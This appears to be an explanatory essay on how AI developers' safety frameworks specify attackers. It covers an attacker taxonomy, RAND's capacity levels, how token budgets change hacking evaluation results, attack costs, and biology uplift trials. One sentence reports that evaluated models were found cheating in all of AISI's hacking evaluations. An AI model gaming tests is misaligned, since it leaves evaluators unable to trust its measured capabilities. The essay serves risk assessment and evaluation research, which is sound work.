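OpenAI leaves the attacker out of its cyber thresholds. A model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Omitting the attacker's skill makes some sense, because human skill adds little when the model does all the work. But somebody still has to pay for the computation, and a model might find a flaw with $1 million of computing time that it would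 miss with $100.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Readers cannot tell from the threshold's wording whether that judgement concerned a criminal gang's budget or a state's. Yet under its framework, OpenAI decides which risks to track by considering whether existing tools already allow the harm "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The cyber thresholds would be clearer if they also specified scale, threat actor and cost. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

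Wording can also change between versions of a policy. Anthropic's upper weapons threshold previously concerned state programmes, but the April 2026 version in Zhang's survey gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example, and these need not belong to a state. Rule-outs under the two versions are therefore claims about different attackers. Meta changed how much help counts. Under its earlier framework, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to meet the threshold, while under the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* it has to "substantially contribute" to one. The newer threshold is easier to reach because a model can contribute substantially to a catastrophe that was already possible without it.

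Microsoft's policy best accounts for the fact that uplift need not rise with skill, because it bases the risk level on both the attacker and the weapon. Giving a PhD-level expert some help with a known weapon counts as medium risk. Giving a medium-skilled person meaningful help with the same weapon counts as high, and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person counts as critical. To apply this scale, an evaluator would have to test people other than experts.

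*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already recommends that developers state explicitly what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how capable the attackers are, from novices to advanced hacking groups. Zhang notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no descriptions of attackers. Zhang's survey will date quickly. Four days before its cut-off, Google DeepMind had already replaced the version that Zhang quotes with the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

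### Six attributes instead of one label

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Bottom tier | Top tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S1–S5) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs with AI | A standard vocabulary for sharing information about cyber threats |
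| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery | Research on how people acquire skills, including those that writing cannot convey |
| Organisational capacity (C1–C5) | One person or a small cluster | Institution with 100 or more members | A study of 254 cases of terrorist organisation |
| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | A distinction from cybersecurity between infrastructure that attackers own and infrastructure that belongs to others |
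| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The cost of past attacks, checked against current prices |
| Time horizon (T1–T5) | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Planning times of terrorist plots and lengths of network intrusions |

Technical sophistication here means skill with AI models, which Zhang separates from knowledge of biology, hacking or another harmful field. The intermediate tiers for money begin at $1,000, $50,000 and $1 million. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million.

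These figures help judge how many attackers are likely to fall into each tier. They are less useful for judging what the same money would buy today, because the attackers in the data had no capable AI model to help them. Zhang also acknowledges that data on the most expensive operations are sparse.

The evidence on time is more mixed. Of 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about a quarter involved no more than 20 days of planning and another quarter involved at least 286. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses how long intruders spend inside a network before being detected, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang concedes that this measure leaves out preparation, and treats both sources only as rough guides. Time to detection also depends partly on how alert the defenders are.

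Two worked examples show how the attributes combine. One is a radicalised graduate researcher, whom Zhang codes as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. The researcher works alone, is trained in microbiology, can use a shared university laboratory, and has one to six months but less than $1,000. The other is a group of five criminals, coded [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. The group has $50,000 to $1 million and better AI skills, but knows less about its target and wants results within a week.

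The researcher has more domain knowledge and more time than the criminals, who have more of everything else. A limit on one attacker's absolute success also applies to another only if the first is at least as strong on every attribute, so a claim about the researcher does not cover the criminals, or the reverse. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide this, as well as the need for different tests. For the researcher, Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps people with real biological training to plan, and for the criminals, whether it speeds up research on a target over several sessions.

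A developer could cover both attackers with a single claim about an imaginary attacker who has the higher tier on each attribute, [S3, P3, C2, I3, F3, T4]. If the model gives that attacker almost no chance of success, the two real ones have almost none either. But the imaginary attacker is stronger than both, so a model might fail this claim even if it would pass for each real attacker. Testing the two profiles separately avoids this problem but requires two tests. With 12,500 possible profiles, a developer can test only a few and has to argue that the rest matter less.

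The examples also show how hard it is to assign tiers consistently. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience with AI beyond consumer interfaces, which fits S1 better than S2, the tier for people who run their own models. The criminals are rated I3, the tier for attackers who control their own infrastructure, but they rent theirs. Explicit tiers at least let a reader notice these discrepancies, which a label like "moderately capable" would not.

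The taxonomy describes only the attacker, not the outcome, the tolerated chance of success or the access mode, though Zhang mostly assumes the attacker has the weights. Zhang wants developers to publish their attacker profiles before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. This would make it harder for developers to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results, though they could still choose a weak one at the start.

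### RAND's single scale

RAND's levels of *operational capacity* (OC) put attackers on a single scale. RAND devised them to work out what it would take to protect a model's weights from theft.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
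| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 (insider) | An employee with far fewer resources | Not specified | Not specified | Access to sensitive parts of the organisation |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

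By definition, each level includes the capacities of all those below it, so a company's defences that hold against OC3 should also hold against OC1 and OC2. The term "well-resourced" says little about an attacker's budget. RAND places "well-resourced terrorist organizations" at OC3, with up to $1 million, while the best-resourced state operations have up to $1 billion.

RAND admits that a single scale is a simplification, and the insider is the clearest example. A disgruntled employee has less money and skill than a group of ten professional hackers but much better access, so neither is stronger overall. RAND puts them at the same level because defending against either takes a similar investment. For each method of attack, it then rates whichever actor at that level is most capable of carrying it out. This keeps the scale in order without assuming a single attacker who has the strengths of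 both.

The levels do not transfer directly to misuse, because they rank people by their ability to break into a company, and a brilliant hacker may know no biology. Google DeepMind relies on this difference when it argues, in a passage Zhang quotes, that the actors who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing it at the OC3 level. But if an OC4 group stole the model and published its weights, novices could use it without stealing anything. A claim about misuse by novices may therefore depend on a claim about theft by much stronger attackers.

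In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reuse the five levels to examine how companies could protect the techniques behind their models. They ask what it would take to secure a given insight against an adversary of a given capability, and leave the organisation to decide which insights and adversaries matter. They also find that the attacker's level sometimes makes little difference. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level, and an employee can give away a compact idea in casual conversation.

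### Rewriting a threshold

OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons is more careful than most, but it still leaves much unspecified. A model reaches it by giving "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. That assistance is judged against what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

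A developer who says a model stays below this threshold might mean the following. Italics mark choices that OpenAI's wording leaves open, and the values are invented.

> As of *1 December 2026*, *version 1 of the model, with web search and without refusals or filters*, raises an attacker's chance of *producing an agent on a fixed list, as confirmed by an independent laboratory*, by at most *2 percentage points* over the best the same attacker could do *with the same money and time* using the tools available in 2021. The attacker is *one person* with *a biology degree but no experience with dangerous pathogens*, who uses the model through *a chat interface without fine-tuning* and spends at most *$20,000 in total* over *six months*.

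Other choices would fit OpenAI's wording equally well. A laboratory technician without a degree also has a basic relevant background, and may be much better than a graduate at practical work. The attacker could also be a team of ten novices who divide the work. Whether a 2-point increase is "meaningful" depends on how many people would try, since a thousand attempts would produce about 20 additional successes and three would probably produce none.

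The rewritten claim gives the attacker the same money and time with and without the model, because measuring uplift requires comparing the same attacker in both cases. Read literally, OpenAI's "unlimited access" would give the person without the model every tool available in 2021, including ones a novice could not afford. That would raise the baseline and make the model's contribution look smaller.

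OpenAI's phrase doesn't even specify which of the two formulas applies. "Counterfactual" suggests uplift, but "enables them to create" could mean that novices must be likely to succeed. The model in the earlier example, which raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 9 per cent, would exceed the 2-point limit in the rewritten claim, but it would fall well below the threshold if "enables" means that success is more likely than not.

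## Compute and money

To assess a claim about misuse by an attacker with $20,000, evaluators need to work out what that money could buy. Much of what an attacker pays for when using a model is *test-time compute*, the computation the model uses while working on a task. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. An agent, a model that works through a task with software tools, uses tokens to plan and check its work as well as to carry out the task. Testers nearly always cap the number of tokens, so their results don't cover attackers who can buy more.

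### One long run or many short ones

An attacker can put all their tokens into one long run, which gives the agent time to explore, notice its mistakes and fix them. Or they can split the tokens among several independent runs and hope that one succeeds. If each run has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each run has a 5 per cent chance of success, 14 runs are more likely than not to include a success. But a model that solves 5 per cent of a set of tasks may always solve the same one task in 20 and never solve the others, in which case repeating the runs would not solve any more tasks.

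A run must also be long enough to finish the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined this in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). The study recorded the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. The longer a task would take a skilled person, the more tokens it needed. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work, though these round figures are only a rough guide because they rise more steeply than AISI's fitted curve. A cap on tokens therefore rules out the longest tasks first. If an attacker splits 10 million tokens into ten runs of 1 million, no run can solve a task that needs 2 million.

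Splitting a fixed budget across a few sessions may work better than using it all on one long session or many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares ways of dividing 100 million tokens among sessions on a shape-packing puzzle. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual scale, a 264-point lead means winning about four comparisons in five. An evaluator who tries only one split may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve for the same money.

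### Raising the cap

Until recently, small token limits mattered little, because agents soon got stuck and wasted any further tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each organisation tested models from November 2025 and earlier on a selection of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both let the agents condense their earlier work so that they could keep going.

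In AISI's tests, agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when their budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took about twice as many tokens as the one before. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That difference could put a model over a danger threshold. AISI cautioned that it had run too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

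The effect is clearest in The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success in April 2026, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

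As of July, no model had completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of these models could carry out the attack. That conclusion would have been correct only for attackers unwilling to pay for more tokens. Success in the simulation is also limited evidence that a model could carry out a real attack, because the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

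Caps also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's *80 per cent time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. For the best models on its hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The upward trend in horizons over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because in May the longest task in the set took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more.

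AISI still used the 2.5-million cap in May, while acknowledging that it understates what models can do. The cap keeps results comparable over time, and without it the newest models solved so many of the tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Using the cap is sensible for following a trend, but the results are a poor basis for ruling out dangerous capability. Other errors can raise scores. In July, AISI announced that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

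### Where extra compute helps

Hacking is an unusually favourable case. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. It added AISI's results on The Last Ones and on a set of 71 smaller hacking tasks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run.

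On the five main benchmarks, each model ran every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the rest it was told only that the answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from its usual level to the tested one. It also compares using the whole tested budget for one run with dividing it among ten.

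| Benchmark | Subject | Usual and tested budgets (tokens) | Gain in percentage points | Success with one run | Success with ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
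| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

The two software benchmarks gained little because evaluators already test them with generous budgets. Raising a smaller budget, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved performance on them by about 25 per cent, according to AISI's July summary. On the smaller hacking tasks, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

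HealthBench is a real exception, since multiplying its tiny usual budget by more than 600 barely changed the results. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the cause might be their set-up or the grading, but a simpler explanation is that a model cannot find out whether its medical advice is right by thinking for longer. AISI likewise finds that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an attack. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right and only 9 when they did not.

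Ten shorter runs did much better than one on HealthBench, but the ten runs were counted as a success if any of their answers was good enough. Someone would still have to pick out the good answer. A hacker can often test each answer on a computer, while a person planning laboratory work may need an expert or weeks of experiments. Extra compute is therefore a weaker substitute for expertise in biology than in hacking, and more of a biological attacker's budget would go to equipment and materials. This is an inference from how the work is done, because none of the seven benchmarks tests laboratory biology.

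A model can also be too weak to benefit from a larger budget. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by nine government testing bodies in which two unnamed open models were given 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task. Doubling the budget to 5 million made almost no difference, even though one model had used up its budget in about 81 per cent of its failed runs on Cybench, the harder of two sets of tasks. Both models' gains had mostly levelled off before 1 million tokens.

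The exercise dates from mid-2025, before the models that AISI found able to use much larger budgets. Its result is still a useful warning that an agent may hit a cap while repeating steps that get it no closer to its goal. Raising the cap and checking whether the success rate rises can show whether this is happening. If the rate has stopped rising over a wide range of budgets, a low score is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, at least with that software and way of working. If it is still rising, the score shows only what the model achieves at that budget. AISI therefore recommends publishing a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score.

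### What $1,000 and $50,000 buy

Large token budgets are often inexpensive. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run in the March study cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The average includes runs that ended early because they succeeded, so an attacker facing a hard task would probably pay more than $10 for each failed run.

The upper limits of the two lowest financial tiers in Zhang's taxonomy are $1,000 and $50,000. The table shows how many runs each sum would buy and the chance of at least one success, assuming each run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding. That one-in-a-thousand figure is invented for illustration.

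| Cost of a run | Runs for $1,000 | Chance of a success | Runs for $50,000 | Chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | 10% | 5,000 | 99% |
| $60 | 16 | 2% | 833 | 57% |

The same model is fairly safe against an attacker with the first budget and unsafe against one with the second. Testers who made five runs would see no success 99.5 per cent of the time, whichever budget they were concerned about. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but they may all fail for the same reason. An attacker who keeps trying against a real company may also get caught, and repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards raise separate difficulties.

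Testers are also at a disadvantage because they must cover many tasks, while an attacker can spend everything on one. At $10 a run, five runs at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. Spending $50,000 on each task would cost about $3.5 million, and spending the $1 million of compute in Magic's threshold on each would cost $71 million. Claims about rich attackers must therefore be partly extrapolated from cheaper runs, and AISI is still developing methods for this.

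The price of a run can also be misleading when successes are rare. Irregular recommends *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Successes are expensive when the cap is very low, because hardly any runs succeed, and when it is very high, because agents waste tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who knows how cost per success varies with the cap would choose the cap between these extremes that makes successes cheapest.

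Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, measured costs of this kind for attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In October 2025 they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 contracts in a simulation, at $1.22 per run and $3,476 in total. The agent found two flaws that an attacker could have exploited to take a total of $3,694. The average cost per flaw found was therefore $1,738, over 1,400 times the cost of a run. With $1,000, an attacker could have checked about 820 contracts and would have had roughly an even chance of finding at least one of the two flaws. With $50,000, they could have checked every contract 14 times, but the later rounds could have added only flaws that the first had missed.

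### Spending on attack and on defence

Defenders can buy compute too, so larger budgets on both sides might cancel out. In *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026), Kassianik, Nelson and Singer compared AI agents on attack and defence. For attack, they used 39 hacking challenges from Cybench. For defence, agents searched computer logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated security incidents. Most runs had a spending limit of $2.10, and the researchers also calculated what each agent would have scored if it had stopped at $0.80.

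On the attack tasks, spending beyond $0.80 raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by 19 percentage points and that of DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, by 10. On the defence tasks, the extra spending added fewer than 3 points to Opus 4.8's score and none to the DeepSeek model's. Doubling the DeepSeek model's limit to $4.20 raised its defence score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent. Kassianik and colleagues explain that an attacking agent can use extra money to recover from false starts, whereas a defending agent often spends it on more searches after missing the crucial evidence.

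This is weaker evidence of an advantage for attackers than it first appears. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining about 3 points on attack and 7 on defence, because it needed less than $0.80 to solve nearly all the attack tasks it was able to solve. The defence questions are also old and public. Opus 4.8 earned half the points without looking at any logs, probably in part because it had seen the answers in training.

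In the study, GPT-5.5 solved 94 per cent of the attack challenges, at $1.16 per solved challenge. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86 per cent at $1.45 each and never refused. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore afford hundreds of successes on problems of this difficulty without using a leading company's model. However, AISI estimated that month that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack challenge, so the study gives no price for it.

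### How a claim ages

A claim about what an attacker can do with $1,000 can become false over time, because the same $1,000 buys more each year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The research organisation Epoch AI gave the same range in February 2026, but cautioned that part of the decline may be an illusion, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in real use.

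Other estimates vary widely. Earlier work by Epoch AI put the yearly decline between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports a median of 73-fold for a widely used index of AI ability, but other ways of averaging the same data gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold.

Suppose an attack costs $50,000 today. If the cost fell fivefold each year, someone with $1,000 could afford the attack after about 29 months. If it fell tenfold each year, this would take about 20 months, and at 73-fold, about 11.

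The most advanced work is meanwhile becoming more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running the leading models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Toby Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's graphs of the length of tasks agents can complete don't show what the work costs. If both trends continue, a dangerous ability may at first be affordable only to rich attackers and then spread to poorer ones.

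These estimates track the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance with any model, so they do not apply directly to a claim about a particular model. Cheaper hardware and competition lower the price of running an existing model, but much of the decline comes from newer models that do the same work with less computation. Xiao and colleagues found that the typical number of tokens per successful attack fell by 70 per cent over four generations of Claude models. The same computing budget would therefore produce about 3.4 times as many successes as six months earlier, but only for an attacker who switched to the newest model. A claim about what a particular model makes possible should stay accurate for longer than a claim about what AI as a whole makes possible.

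Testers can allow for falling prices by testing with more money than the attacker has. If they expect prices to fall tenfold in a year, a claim about attackers with $1,000 that must hold for a year requires tests with $10,000. Blaze and colleagues' 14 extra key bits provided a similar margin for 20 years, but allowed for computing power growing only about 1.6-fold a year. At fivefold growth a year, a 20-year margin would require testing with about 10¹⁴ times the attacker's budget, which is impossible. The practical alternative is to give the claim an expiry date and repeat the tests.

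### Making up for a weaker model

Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by using more test-time compute. Ruiloba Portilla studied this because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had proposed an international ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Someone might get round such a ban by training a smaller model and letting it work for longer.

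Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best model in each group needed to score 70 per cent on a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed about 111,000 tokens, and those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives a higher estimate of the increase for a tenfold reduction in training compute, at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold. Both figures lie within an earlier estimate of 10- to 100-fold. The cost in dollars may rise by less, since models trained with less compute are often smaller and cheaper per token.

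Using more tokens can make up for less training only up to a point. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. How much extra tokens help also depends on the task. OpenAI has released two open-weight models, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of using tools to serve customers. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder tests, though one pair of models is weak evidence for a rule.

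An attacker who cannot get the best model can therefore match some of its ability by running a weaker one for longer, especially on the easier parts of an attack. Lack of access to a developer's strongest model prevents poorly funded criminals from causing some harm only if the models they can get stop improving with longer runs before they can cause that harm, or if running them long enough would cost more than the criminals have. The developer cannot establish either by testing only its strongest model.

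## Expertise and what uplift studies measure

Extra computation helps an attacker least when a person has to judge the answer or do the work by hand. Expertise matters more for these tasks, and researchers run uplift trials to study how far AI can make up for a lack of it. A trial's result is an estimate for one adversary class, people like the participants, and it depends on which models they used, how many hours they had, what help the control group received and what counted as success.

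Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that an AI evaluation is an experiment and supports claims only about the conditions it tested. For example, according to Batalis, a model's ability to find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that it could help a user whose own experiment has failed.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site let 153 novices use a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The participants worked alone with low-risk materials on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions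 for reaching it. They also had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or email anyone for advice. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

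The main measure of success was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 12.6), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent, 2.8 to 14.5). The table adds the results for each task, with completion rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

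| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
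| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Nine successes are too few to reveal a small effect. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants can change the result, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The planners had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Specialists and skilled forecasters in a companion survey had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6 per cent, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent.

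The interval for the difference stops at 6.9 points, so the trial is good evidence against the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected but poor evidence against a small gain. The rewritten version of OpenAI's threshold allowed an uplift of at most 2 points, and this trial could not show that the uplift was that small even for its own participants. If the true success rate were 6 per cent with or without AI, a trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 2-point increase.

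Some results suggest that AI helped with parts of the work. People with AI finished the cell task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at the cell task, compared with 63 per cent of those without. The difference was statistically significant, but this was one of several comparisons, and it leaves out people who gave up.

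In an exploratory analysis, Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed it. Their statistical model gave a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The result on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead can carry through to the end. Because so few people had succeeded, they also added an analysis that combined all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

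Partial progress still matters for a safety claim, because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, and an attacker can usually take another month.

### Averages and individuals

A trial measures a group's average success rate, whereas an indexed claim covers every attacker in the class. A rate of 5 per cent could mean that everyone had a one-in-20 chance or that one person in 20 was almost certain to succeed. The claim that no novice has more than a 10 per cent chance of success would be true in the first case and false in the second.

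The results suggest that participants differed a good deal. Of the 128 who attended regularly, 26 assembled DNA and 22 produced the virus. Nine did both, compared with the four or five expected if success at one had been unrelated to success at the other.

It is less clear why some participants did better than others. Within this inexperienced group, prior biology experience did not predict success at growing cells, but scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning did. Participants averaged about 115 on that test, where the general average is 100, so they were probably more able than most people with as little laboratory experience. Developers hardly mention this kind of ability in their thresholds, though Magic comes closest by referring to a "talented" undergraduate.

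### Where the plans went wrong

The AI group did slightly worse than the internet group at assembling DNA. The models might have been expected to help most with this task because it begins with choices a person can make at a computer, such as which pieces of DNA to combine and how to join them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill.

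In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans revised this account in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA that happened to include the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, 29 of those also used a method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

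The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, about twice what the original count implied. The models often gave wrong answers at the planning stage, and this bad advice is probably part of why the trial did not find uplift. But 17 people with a workable plan also failed, so good advice would not have been enough for everyone.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have succeeded. That is 32 per cent of the AI group, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. This rough estimate of how much the bad plans mattered is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those with a bad plan would have failed anyway.

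They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 2025 models gave much worse answers to badly written questions, which novices are especially likely to ask. The trial's result has therefore become poor evidence about current models. But retesting the models shows only that their advice has improved. A new trial would be needed to establish whether novices can now turn that advice into a working product.

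### Novices at a computer

Another trial published in February 2026 found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. Their accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

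The trial used eight sets of tests. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Only one or two people attempted each written question, so one unusually good or careless participant could noticeably change a test's result.

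| | Laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues | Computer trial, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little or no laboratory experience | 57 novices in biology, some with experience of testing AI |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025, without screening classifiers | Leading models of mid-2025, with safeguards |
| Time allowed | 156 hours in total | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
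| Help for the control group | Internet, but no advice from other people | Internet, plus a key paper for one task |
| Success | A physical product that passed a blind check | A correct answer or working code |
| Main result | 5% with AI, 7% without | 17% with AI, 5% without |

The trials tested different things, so they don't contradict each other. Many of the written questions only required participants to select correct statements from a list. Batalis illustrates how much a list can help by asking readers to name the capital of Laos, first from memory and then from four options.

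A confident mistake also does less harm on a written test, where it loses one question, than in a laboratory, where it can spoil weeks of work. A person who trusts the wrong answer may look for the fault elsewhere. When people with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they scored only about 45 per cent on average.

Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests for which expert results were available. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28 per cent and the experts 22 per cent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the results are weak evidence of how the novices would have compared with experts given as much time.

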